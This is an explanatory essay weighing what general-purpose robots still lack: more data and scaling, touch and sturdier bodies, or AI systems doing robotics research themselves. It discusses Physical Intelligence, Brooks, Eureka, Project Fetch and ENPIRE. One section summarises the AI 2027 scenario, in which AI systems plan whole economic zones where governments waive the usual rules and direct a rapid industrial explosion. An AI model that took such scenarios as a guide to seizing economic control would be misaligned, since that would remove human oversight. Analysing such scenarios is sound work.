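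Physical Intelligence credits the training recipe for these results more than the network's design, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. If the company is right, these results are an example of progress without a breakthrough.

The most recent step came on 13 October 2026, when Physical Intelligence and its rival Generalist both opened waiting lists for paid access to their best models, as Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* describes. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says that its early partners ran into very different problems, such as an inside-out garment or an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop. Each fix involved much the same loop of collecting demonstrations, training, testing on the robot, and using the failures to choose what to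 collect next. Almond, which makes a two-armed robot, spent four days on this loop and got its robot to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly.

Four days is very fast by the standards of industrial automation. But every partner still had to go through the process, so this is progress on fixed jobs. Giving a household robot four days of demonstrations for each new appliance, such as a kettle, would be impractical.

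### The evidence on scaling

There is good evidence that broad pretraining helps robots, but it does not show that more pretraining will keep helping until they can work anywhere. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute study that compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with models trained for single tasks. Across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. About 96% of the attempts were simulated, so the real-world evidence is much thinner than the total suggests, though 1,800 real attempts is still a lot for robotics. Rivière and Denain also note that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model.

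A smaller comparison isolates the effect of adding data. Weave, which makes laundry-folding robots, fine-tuned two versions of a Physical Intelligence model, one pretrained with Weave's recordings and one without. The version pretrained with the recordings had 42% fewer repeated missed grasps and 50% fewer human interventions, according to figures Physical Intelligence published. The added data came from the same company and the same kind of job as the test, so the result supports collecting data from customers but provides little evidence about transfer.

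A *scaling law* would be much stronger evidence. It's a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how errors fall as data grows. The usual form is

E = cN^(−α)

where E is the error rate, N is the amount of data, and c and α are constants. Everything depends on α. If it is 0.5, halving the errors takes 4 times as much data. If it is 0.1, halving them takes 1,024 times as much.

The scaling laws published for robots cover a narrow range of tasks. In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues proposed one for robots that learn manipulation by imitation. In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, Jun Jin questions whether a law based on so few kinds of task can be trusted, when everyday human activity is so much more diverse. The concern is fair, because a law that holds when a robot handles new mugs and tables may not hold when it is given new kinds of task.

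Danfei Xu of Georgia Tech uses a different source of data, first-person recordings of people doing things with their hands. He told a forum in Shanghai in July 2026 that his team had about 20,000 hours of these recordings and had observed scaling behaviour on some complex manipulation tasks, as 董 reports in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青：先跨过数据、表征与闭环“三堵墙”*. The recordings capture actions that teleoperation tends to miss, such as kneading dough or opening a door with an elbow. Xu added that they can't replace robot data, because people and robots have different joints and make contact with objects differently.

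Generalist, which pretrains on a large body of real-world robot interaction, is perhaps the purest example of the bet on scale. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* mentions a demonstration in which Generalist's GEN-1.5 model learned new tasks from just a few examples. If that held up across many tasks, it would be strong evidence for scaling, because GPT-3 was remarkable for needing few examples. For now it is the company's own demonstration, and Construction Physics advises taking such demonstrations "with a large grain of salt".

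### The data gap

Language models could train on text that people had already put on the web. Robot data still has to be made, and there isn't nearly enough of it.

At the Shanghai forum, Yao Maoqing, a senior executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, said that leading language models train on at least 10,000 times as much data as is available for robots today. He estimated that the field may need about 100 million hours of data before a robot can follow open-ended instructions and do everyday tasks out of the box. Yao also chairs a company that sells robot data, so he has a financial interest in a high estimate. He gave no derivation that others could check, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

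Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot could work 20 hours a day. If 10,000 robots each recorded for that long, they would record 10,000 × 20 × 365 = 73 million hours a year and reach Yao's figure of 100 million hours in 500 days. The table compares this hypothetical fleet with some existing collections.

| Collection | Hours | Time the fleet would need |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's own data for π0 (2024) | 10,000 | 1 hour |
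| Xu's recordings of people (2026) | 20,000 | 2 hours |
| Pretraining data of Dyna Robotics, a start-up (2026) | over 200,000 | 1 day |
| Yao's estimate of what robots need | 100 million | 500 days |

A fleet of that size is now plausible. A Shanghai official told the same forum that AgiBot had built its 15,000th robot by the end of June 2026.

Human operators are a bigger constraint than robots. Collecting 73 million hours entirely through teleoperation would require about 40,000 full-time operators, each working 1,800 hours a year. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that would cost nearly $1.5 billion a year, slightly more than the $1.4 billion that the robot maker NEURA recently raised. A rich company or a government could afford it. It would be cheaper to let robots record data while they do paid work without supervision, but they would have to be good enough for customers to pay for.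 This is why companies care so much about getting merely adequate robots into warehouses and laundries first.

A dataset of 100 million hours would be 10,000 times as large as π0's. Under the formula above, that would cut errors by a factor of 100 if α is 0.5, but by a factor of only 2.5 if α is 0.1. Yao expects only a basic success rate of 70% to 80% on common tasks. A household robot that fails at a quarter of what it tries would not be very useful, so it would then need a good deal of practice.

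Yao's 100 million hours is more than 6,000 times the roughly 16,000 hours that LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a child starts with whatever evolution has built in. Still, it suggests that today's methods use data very wastefully, and that a better way of learning could shrink the gap faster than any fleet of robots collecting more data. Finding one might well count as a breakthrough, but not necessarily in reasoning or physics.

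### Why hours may be the wrong unit

The number of hours recorded is an incomplete measure of robot data, because some hours are more useful for training than others. AgiBot says that its robots carried out nearly 65,000 operations on an electronics production line over six days, with a success rate of 99.99%. That rate is excellent for the factory, but it leaves only six or seven failures to learn from. The better a robot gets at a fixed job, the less it can learn from each extra hour on that job, so 10,000 robots in identical warehouses might record 73 million hours without learning anything about kitchens.

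Companies have noticed this problem. Ma Yecheng, chief scientist of Dyna Robotics, told the forum that the most valuable recordings show a robot making a mistake, recovering and finishing the job. The quality labels in π0.7 also address it by making bad recordings usable.

Jin, a roboticist at the University of Alberta, goes further and argues that no fixed dataset can be enough, however large. A robot has limited memory and computing power, while the world presents an effectively unlimited variety of objects, layouts, materials and human preferences. Even a slight change can turn a task from the training data into an unfamiliar one, so a robot has to keep learning after it is deployed. For that it needs "effective experience", which Jin measures by how much an interaction improves later behaviour. By this measure, 10,000 easy successes may be worth less than one failure followed by a correction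 and a recovery.

Jin supports this with two of his own experiments. In one, his team put unfamiliar obstacles in the way of a policy trained to grasp objects, then tried to steer its movements around them without retraining. Gentle steering didn't move the arm enough, and strong steering produced movements that no longer made sense. Their method struck a better balance, but Jin concludes that steering can only shift a movement, not create a kind of movement the policy never learned. In the other experiment, a model trained on everyday human activities helped with surgical tasks only where the activities and tasks shared the right structure.

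These experiments used small models, as Jin points out, so they can't show what happens at a far larger scale. Some of his other evidence is also weak. The company behind π0 collected about 95% of the model's training data itself, and Jin infers from this that simulation and data from other sources don't help much. But a company might prefer its own recordings for other reasons, and the company added human videos and web data when it trained π0.7.

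Jin's title claims more than his argument supports. The world's endless variety doesn't mean a robot must have seen all of it, any more than a language model must have read every possible sentence. Elsewhere in the talk, Jin says that the field has not yet shown that pretraining alone is enough, which is clearly true. Physical Intelligence doesn't seem to disagree, given how much effort it puts into practice and into its customers' failures.

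The company and Jin differ mostly on where the learning should happen. The company collects failures from many robots, retrains a central model and sends it back out. Jin wants each robot to keep learning on its own. He thinks the company's kind of further training is hard to scale because the surprises never stop. But if a central model improved every month from the failures of 10,000 robots, a household might not notice the difference, provided that a robot's mistakes with anything new did little harm. Dropping a sock does no damage, but a robot would have to handle a pan of hot oil correctly the first time.

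Jin has proposed testing his view by plotting a robot's shortfall from the best available behaviour against its effective experience, while an evaluator keeps introducing surprises. A robot with only pretraining should start well and then do worse at each new surprise. His curves are only sketches so far, because no benchmark of this kind exists.

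## The case that touch and the body matter more

The recordings that train models like π0 contain almost no touch data. A third group of researchers thinks that this gap, along with the limits of robot bodies, will hold robots back however well they reason and however much recorded data they train on.

### Why reasoning may be the easy part

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the example of language models, which can solve mathematics olympiad problems at gold-medal standard but cannot write the answer with a pencil.

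Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made human brains so good at both that people don't notice the difficulty. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On his account, long division feels harder than it is because people do it with a brain that evolved for other work, which is why tens of billions of neurons produce only about one digit a second.

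If Moravec is right, machines may get very good at reasoning and remain clumsy. That would suggest that a breakthrough in reasoning isn't enough for embodied AI. Robots might still need reasoning, but it is unlikely to be the last ability they gain.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, offers a more careful version of the evolutionary argument. Storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take about 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so it can't encode finished motor skills. Evolution could only improve the brain's layout, the way it learns, and supporting parts of the body such as the eyes. Erdil expects those improvements to be greatest for abilities that are both ancient and very useful for survival, so he thinks the abstract parts of mathematics and science will be automated before the work of plumbers,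 car mechanics and surgeons. He also suggests a rough test. The more the best people outperform the average person after equal training, the sooner a machine should be able to do the task. By this test, mathematics, where ability varies enormously, should be automated before picking up a glass, which almost everyone can do.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the paradox, pointing out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but AI researchers rarely discuss either. If they leave out all such tasks, the ones that remain are bound to fit the paradox. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines until deep learning transformed it around 2012. He thinks the paradox gives false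 comfort to people who count on robotics staying hard.

His point about selection is convincing. Robots are still much worse with pencils than language models are at mathematics, but we can't predict from that how long the difference will last. Physical Intelligence has an explanation that doesn't involve evolution: the web is full of written reasoning but contains very little about how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan. If that is right, the paradox is mostly a result of missing data.

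### Robots without a model of the world

Brooks took the evolutionary argument as a reason to build AI starting with the body. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he criticised the usual design, in which sensors feed a symbolic description of the world, a central program reasons about it, and the motors carry out the program's decisions. He instead connected sensing directly to action, in layers that could each produce some behaviour alone. He argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough doesn't need an internal copy.

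His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices stealing empty drink cans from desks. It worked like this:

1. A laser system found a can and turned the robot until its arm was in front of it. The laser system sent the arm no message.
2. The arm's own program watched the wheels. When they stopped turning, the arm started to search.
3. The arm brought two fingers to either side of the can. The can broke an infrared beam between them, and the hand closed.
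4. Once the hand had grasped something, the arm pulled back.

Herbert would take a can that someone put directly into its hand, because it had no plan to interrupt. Another robot, the one-kilogram, six-legged Genghis, walked over rough ground without any central record of where its body or even a single leg was. It used 12 force sensors, a simple kind of touch, to adapt to the ground and lift its feet over obstacles, while other designers used a model for this.

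These robots show that some competent behaviour needs no central model, but a robot can't look again to check something that is no longer visible, such as which of eight closed cupboards it has already searched. Brooks's group soon built a robot called Toto that stored a map, though spread across many small behaviours. Brooks listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem, and admitted that his side relied on hope as much as its opponents did. *Intelligence without reason*, his 1991 paper, more modestly suggests that studying what humans share with other animals may constrain theories of higher thought.

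### What fingers feel

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies will not get dexterous robots by showing them videos of human hands. His examples are Figure, which had announced it would train its robots on first-person video of people doing chores, and Tesla, which had workers film their tasks with five cameras mounted on helmets and backpacks. Brooks has a stake in this debate, since his own company sells warehouse robots on wheels and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't make humanoids.

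His case starts with the anatomy of the human hand, whose hairless skin has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Biologists have found 15 families of neurons involved in touch. Some respond to stretched skin, and others to the faint vibrations of an object just starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also detect muscle length and force.

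An experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden shows how much touch matters. A woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, fumbled with the one she finally got, and took about four times as long.

Cameras record none of these sensations. Teleoperation isn't much better, because the operator gets little or no force feedback from the robot. Brooks also argues that more data of the same kind won't solve the problem. The great successes of learning from raw data, he says, weren't really raw:

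- Speech recognition starts with sound that has been filtered and split into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep whatever a listener needs.
- Image recognition took off with networks that look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, a design inspired by the visual systems of cats and monkeys.
- Language models start with writing, an ancient technology for storing speech, cut into word fragments.

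For touch, people have no comparable way to record a sensation, store it and play it back.

This is a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't prove that learning without touch will fail. There are only three cases, and some later image models have dropped the specialised networks he describes. The match experiment doesn't prove it either. The woman did eventually light the match, and she had learned to handle matches with touch before losing it, while a robot that never had touch might learn to rely on something else. A reader put this last objection to Brooks, who answered that he wasn't ruling out other kinds of sensor, only the idea that ordinary cameras would be enough.

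Brooks also objects that a robot's policy goes straight from sensing to acting, whereas he thinks people handling objects often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This objection fits less neatly with his early work. If he is right, better sensors would not be enough, and robots would also have to learn to plan a sequence of grips and pushes, which partly supports the view that reasoning comes first.

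### Why large robots fall harder

Brooks also argues that humanoids' legs make them dangerous. When today's humanoids become unstable, they use powerful motors to add energy to their movements and stay upright. If a robot falls anyway, its metal legs may be accelerating fast and can badly injure anyone they hit. People who have stood next to a small humanoid tend to underestimate this danger.

Multiplying every length in a robot by s multiplies its volume, and so its mass, by s³. Brooks calculates that the energy needed to move it in the same way also grows by a factor of s³, so a robot 50% taller needs about 3.4 times as much energy and one twice as tall needs 8 times as much. The strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only by a factor of s². A robot twice as tall therefore has 8 times the weight on legs only 4 times as strong, and needs proportionally thicker legs,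 which add more weight.

His factor of 8 is right for two robots moving at the same speed, but it understates the energy of a fall because the larger robot also falls from twice the height. The energy released is mgh, where h is the height of the robot's centre of mass. A 15 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.45 metres would release about 66 joules. Doubling every length gives 120 kg at 0.9 metres, which would release about 1,060 joules, or 16 times as much.

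Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-sized walking robot, which rules out having one help someone out of bed. His advice is an argument against legs, at least in their current form. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, told Scientific American that he prefers a robot with two arms on a wheeled base for the same reason. Such a robot could still empty a dishwasher, though stairs would remain a problem.

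### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some researchers reverse the claim that robots need better reasoning and say that general intelligence needs a body. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that language models learn from fixed datasets, pick up correlations rather than causes, and have no stake in whether what they produce is true. The three researchers say true understanding is possible only for agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it.

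The best-known evidence for this view is a 1963 experiment with pairs of kittens on a carousel. In each pair, one kitten controlled the movement and the other was a passenger. Both saw the same things, but only the active kitten developed normal vision. Paolo and colleagues add that every known form of intelligence has had a body.

The obvious objection is that systems without bodies have become very good at things thought to require one. Brooks, who has spent his career arguing that bodies matter, grants that language models became fluent and could answer general questions from experience of language alone, which astonished him and most other researchers. Paolo and colleagues could reply that this isn't *true* understanding. But if no performance by a bodiless system could count as understanding, their claim is true only by definition and gives no reason to expect that reasoning will stall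 until robots improve.

Paolo and colleagues also define embodiment so broadly that their claim has little bearing on robots. An intelligent router in a telephone network counts as embodied, because it senses traffic, acts on it and learns from the results. By that standard, a program that writes software, runs it and learns from the errors should count too. The kitten experiment doesn't show that a body is enough for learning to reason, since the passenger kitten had a body too but lacked control. It supports learning by acting, at least for kittens, and a machine may be able to do that inside a computer. Paolo and colleagues even allow that language models could serve as a starting point for embodied agents, much as newborns arrive with built-in expectations. So their paper gives robot makers no reason to expect that machines need physical bodies before they can reason.

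### Turning a key by sight

The most direct challenge to Brooks's argument about touch came three months after his essay. He had cited Holson's "Robot Olympics" to show how far robots were from human dexterity. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 challenges. One of its robots picked up a key from a table, turned it around in its grippers without putting it down, and used it in a lock. Another robot spread peanut butter on bread. Holson had thought both tasks would need force sensing, but he told Scientific American that the company's robots had none.

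The robots have cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. When a gripper squeezes something, its rubber fingertips bend, and the object may too, so the policy can learn to estimate the force from the images. The 300-gram glass discussed earlier needs a grip of about 3 newtons when dry and more than 7 when wet. If a fingertip bends by 1 millimetre per newton, it would bend by about 3 millimetres for the dry glass and more than 7 for the wet one, a difference easily visible in images from a nearby camera.

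It couldn't do so with hard fingertips, in dirty dishwater or inside a pocket. Timing is another limit, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second captures one or two while a dropped glass falls its first centimetre. A person may feel the vibration before the glass has moved noticeably.

The average success rate of about 52% also leaves plenty of room for improvement. The robots got 72% of the way through a task on average, so if a success counts as 100%, the failed attempts got about 42% of the way ((0.72 − 0.52) / 0.48). How serious these failures are depends on whether the robot can try again. If each attempt at a lock succeeded independently 52% of the time, three attempts would open the door 89% of the time (1 − 0.48³), but a robot that drops and breaks a wet glass can't retry. Physical Intelligence says that it did not do everything it could to raise the success rate, so the failures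 don't show that the robots needed touch. To find out, someone would have to train the same robot on the same jobs with and without force sensors.

The demonstration refutes a strong version of Brooks's view, that cameras can't support fine manipulation at all. It is weaker evidence against his complaint that robots learn one task at a time, because the company collected separate data for each task. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robots fail.

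### Robots that do feel

Other companies have added touch. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon, calls the typical robot "numb and dumb" because when it hits something unexpected, it either stops or keeps pushing without detecting the contact. Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan senses when it touches something and how hard it is pressing. Amazon compares the robot's hand to a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener. The ruler pushes aside items already in a storage compartment, two paddles hold the new item with a grip suited to its size and shape, and small conveyor belts slide it in. According to The Robot Report, Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the items in its warehouses.

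Vulcan supports Brooks on touch but not on human-like hands. It needed to sense contact and force, but it didn't need fingers or anywhere near the 17,000 receptors of a human hand. Because Vulcan does only one job, it can't show how much touch a household robot would need.

Robot hands have also become more capable in 2026, although the public evidence is mostly company demonstrations. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a newsletter from early in the year, notes that Figure released its new dexterity videos just as Physical Intelligence was winning Holson's contest. Helix 02 uses palm cameras and touch-sensitive fingertips, a change of emphasis for Figure, which Brooks had criticised four months earlier for relying on video. The videos don't show how much the fingertips contribute, because the palm cameras might have been enough. Skin also senses more than force,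 including stretching, texture and slip.

### Whether hardware is a separate requirement

Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* attributes the shortage of general-purpose robots to a lack of physical intuition rather than hardware. The best argument for that view comes from a participant in the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* People controlling robots remotely can already fold sheets, carry boxes and get around cluttered rooms. If software could control the same robot as well as a person does, with the same sensors, robots would be wildly profitable almost immediately. On this argument, the hardware must already be good enough.

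The argument suggests testing a robot by having a practised operator control it using only what its sensors report. If the operator can do the job, the robot's body is adequate and the missing part is software. If not, advances in reasoning or physics-informed learning won't help until somebody changes the machine.

Turning a key passes the test, because people had to demonstrate it by teleoperation before the robot could learn it. Two of Holson's gold-medal tasks fail, because Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. The magazine article's example of finding one shirt in a packed gym bag would probably fail too. A person does that by feel, but an operator with a camera feed would see only the dark inside of the bag.

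The original claim leaves out hands and touch, which are a separate requirement, but how much they matter depends on the threshold. Many household jobs seem to need neither human-like fingers nor touch, so a robot could get much of the way to the adaptable threshold with simple grippers and cameras. But a machine that can do *most* manual work would have to reach into places it can't see, handle slippery things without a second attempt, and steady a person who is about to fall. It isn't clear whether that takes a breakthrough or only patient engineering. Brooks expects years of research, partly because nobody knows which features of touch are worth recording.

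Batteries are a weaker candidate. AP News' *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia* (2025) describes robots that occasionally froze for a battery change, but UBTECH's Walker S2, a factory humanoid, can swap its own battery. If a charge lasted two hours and a swap took five minutes, the robot would lose 4% of its time. That would make the work more expensive, but not impossible.

Durability may matter more for the economy-wide threshold. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers with the strength and working life that industry needs, and the dominant robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Housework is also hard on hands. In IEEE Spectrum, Holson asks for splash-resistant hands for his wet challenges, "or a whole bunch of spares". If a pair of hands cost $10,000 and lasted 1,000 hours, it would add $10 to the cost of every hour's work,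 on top of the cost of the rest of the robot.

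## The case that digital AI will solve robotics

Robots still need durable hands, a good way to record touch and better training methods, all of which would have to come from research. Some people expect AI systems that exist only on computers to do most of that research, far faster than human roboticists could. These systems would write the simulators, invent the training methods and design the hardware.

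On this view, reasoning comes first because a system that reasons well enough to do research speeds up everything else. The robots themselves may not need to reason much, and one designed by such a system might be as simple as Brooks's robot Herbert, which collected soda cans. Supporters don't have to claim that people would never solve robotics on their own, so the position fits the weakest reading of "requires", on which a breakthrough only saves time.

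### From automated research to an industrial explosion

The argument has a software step and a production step. In the software step, automated research finds the methods robots need to do manual work. In the production step, robots help build more robots and factories, so output grows exponentially.

Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill call the production step an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, the research organisation where both work, they divide it into three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then machines become able to reproduce themselves without people. The last phase is atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble products atom by atom. They discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits natural resources would set. They also argue that the case for runaway self-improvement is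 stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a factory able to build a second factory doubles output without any new ideas, whereas software improves only when somebody finds one.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, largely agrees with Forethought and gives figures for both steps. By mid-2028 in the story, copies of one AI system think roughly 200 times as fast as people, so they do a century of thinking in six months. The United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans everything and governments waive the usual rules. At first, people do the building, following instructions the AI sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. They convert existing factories to make robots, and the robots help build better factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

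The scenario rests on three main assumptions about speed:

- Factories convert about five times as fast as American industry did in the Second World War. *AI 2027* calls this a reasonable but very uncertain guess for a project run by a million superintelligences.
- A robot economy that traded with nobody would double in about a year. Trade with the human economy makes it faster.
- Economic growth as a whole speeds up by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32 times. The world economy now doubles roughly every 20 years, so it would double every seven or eight months.

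To support the one-year figure, *AI 2027* compares a car factory's weight with the weight of the cars it makes in a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about 2 tons each, or 1.5 million tons. If the plant has the same weight per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 0.6 million tons and produces its own weight in cars in about five months.

This figure leaves out the suppliers. If the steelworks, battery plants and parts makers that serve the factory weighed four times as much as the factory, the whole chain would need two years to produce its own weight. Cars can't build a car factory, so even the corrected figure only shows how quickly heavy industry can produce heavy goods. It is compatible with a one-year doubling time but isn't much evidence for one.

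### Letting a language model write the rewards

The direct evidence for the software step begins with reward functions. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error, and a reward function is a formula that scores its actions. Writing a good one is tedious. In a survey of reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were not the best possible.

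Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed this job to GPT-4, the leading language model of the time. Their system works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 different reward functions.
2. The simulator trains a policy with each of them and measures how well the policy does the task.
3. A program summarises how each part of the best reward function behaved during training.
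4. GPT-4 uses the summary to write 16 improved versions. The search runs for five rounds.

In one example, a robot hand must turn an object to a target position. Part of the reward is e^(−kd), where d measures how far the object is from the target and k sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. GPT-4 raised k from 20 to 30. For a near miss with d = 0.05, that cuts this part of the reward from 0.37 to 0.22, which increases the reward for closing the remaining gap. GPT-4 also changed the formula that rewards keeping the fingertips close to the object, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

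Ma and colleagues tried this on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, running the whole search five times per task for a total of 400 reward functions each. They report that Eureka beat expert human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to be 24 of the 29 tasks, which the detailed results describe as tasks where Eureka did better than the human rewards or about as well. The result is still strong, since active researchers wrote the human rewards for tasks they had designed themselves.

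Eureka's most famous demonstration, a five-fingered hand spinning a pen, took place entirely in simulation. The method depends on simulation because trying 400 reward functions is practical only when a computer can run thousands of attempts a minute. A follow-up called DrEureka also chose simulator settings to help a policy work on a real robot, but it made all its revisions in simulation before moving to the robot.

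### A robot dog, with and without Claude

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic tested how much AI helps people work with a real robot. Eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in a warehouse trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned them to two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude, the company's AI model. Both teams began with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and laser sensor, and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

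The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On four programming tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team 361. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed some incorrect claims online, gave up on the easiest method of connecting, and made progress only after the organisers gave them a hint.

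Claude didn't help with everything. Once connected to its robot, the team without Claude was quicker to write a steering program and to track the robot's position, although its program was harder to use. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. That team also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball on its own.

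As Anthropic acknowledges, two teams on one day are a tiny sample. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so part of the gap may come from suddenly having to work without it.

Before the experiment, Anthropic had checked whether its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone. It couldn't even connect to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Averaged over three trials, Opus 4.7 finished the same four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds:

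| | Time for the four tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | under 10 minutes | 1,045 |

The part of this evidence that best supports the position is that Anthropic had made no special effort to improve the model at robotics, which suggests that general progress in AI carries over to work on robots.

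But the four tasks were mostly about software. Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but had too little control over where it knocked the ball. People can fetch the ball with a controller after a little practice, by watching where it goes and correcting the next push. Ilie and colleagues add that the experiment didn't involve low-level control, such as writing a policy for the motors. They think current models could probably manage the fetching with more time and better supporting software, as one of their more experienced colleagues did.

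### Coding agents with robots of their own

A more demanding test is to let AI do robotics research on real machines. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, gave coding agents control of eight workstations where a two-armed robot could practise. Coding agents are language models that write and run programs on their own, and these were built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6.

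People first record a few minutes of successes and failures. The agent uses the recordings to write a program that can tell the two apart, and it also writes a routine that puts the objects back after each attempt. People check its work, and from then on the agent works alone. It reads research papers, edits the training code, runs the new policy on the robot, studies the failures and tries again. If there are several robots, each has its own agent, and the agents copy one another's best ideas.

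Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on fiddly jobs such as putting pins into a box with 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. But they count a run as a success if the robot manages the job within eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on 40% of them would reach 99% with one attempt and eight retries (1 − 0.6⁹). They point out that the attempts aren't independent, because the robot sees what went wrong and can adjust, and that recovering from mistakes is a useful skill. That's a fair point for pins, but less so for wet glasses, which may break when the robot drops them.

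The most informative result concerns Push-T, a task in which the robot nudges a T-shaped block into an outline without gripping it. All three AI research agents solved it in simulation, two of them in about two hours. Two of the three failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movements varied far more between attempts than they had in the simulator.

With eight robots instead of one, Push-T took about two hours instead of five, a 2.5-fold speedup, but used 16 robot-hours instead of 5. The robots sat idle for longer because the agents spent more time reading about one another's experiments. Token use also rose faster than the number of robots (tokens are the units of text that a language model processes). If each further eightfold increase in robots gave the same speedup, 64 robots would be only about six times as fast as one. Better agents may well reduce the idle time.

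The agents could read the force on the gripper's motors. Xiao and colleagues found that this crude substitute for touch was crucial for noticing when something slipped, which supports the case for touch.

Other projects suggest that much of the work is routine engineering. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that trained a four-legged robot to walk in simulation. Much of its job was sorting out problems such as a simulator that wouldn't start properly. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent train and test robot policies unattended. Because robot policies and hardware fail so often, the system measures each tool's reliability and discards the measurement whenever the tool changes. A person can safely leave the system running, but in the one case Yu measured, the agent was no better than a human at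 choosing which version of the policy to keep.

Together, these experiments show that AI can already do much of a robotics engineer's work. None of them shows AI discovering something about robot learning that people had missed, which the software step ultimately requires.

### What still has to happen in the real world

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that robots would quickly follow. An AI that does AI research can test a better successor entirely on a computer, but testing a robotics method requires running it on a robot, which is slow and expensive, and mistakes can break things.

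Reliability is especially slow to check. To be 95% confident that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At two minutes each, that takes one robot 100 hours. If an AI system proposed 100 promising policies, testing them all this way would take 10,000 robot-hours. A thousand robots could do it in 10 hours, so a rich company could solve this problem by buying enough robots.

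Buying more robots doesn't speed up tests of wear. If a new skin for robot fingers has to survive a month of heavy use, the test takes a month however many robots there are. Inference Magazine therefore considers hardware a harder obstacle than software. Even perfect software would not make a weak hand stronger. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, but NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry only 9 and the Shadow hand, an advanced five-fingered model, only 4. The magazine looks at projects that might help, funded by ARIA, a British research agency. One group is developing a skin whose electrical conductivity changes with pressure. Another is stacking layers of liquid droplets and electrodes that squeeze together like a muscle. AI could suggest materials and layouts for these projects, but people would still have to make the parts and test how long they last.

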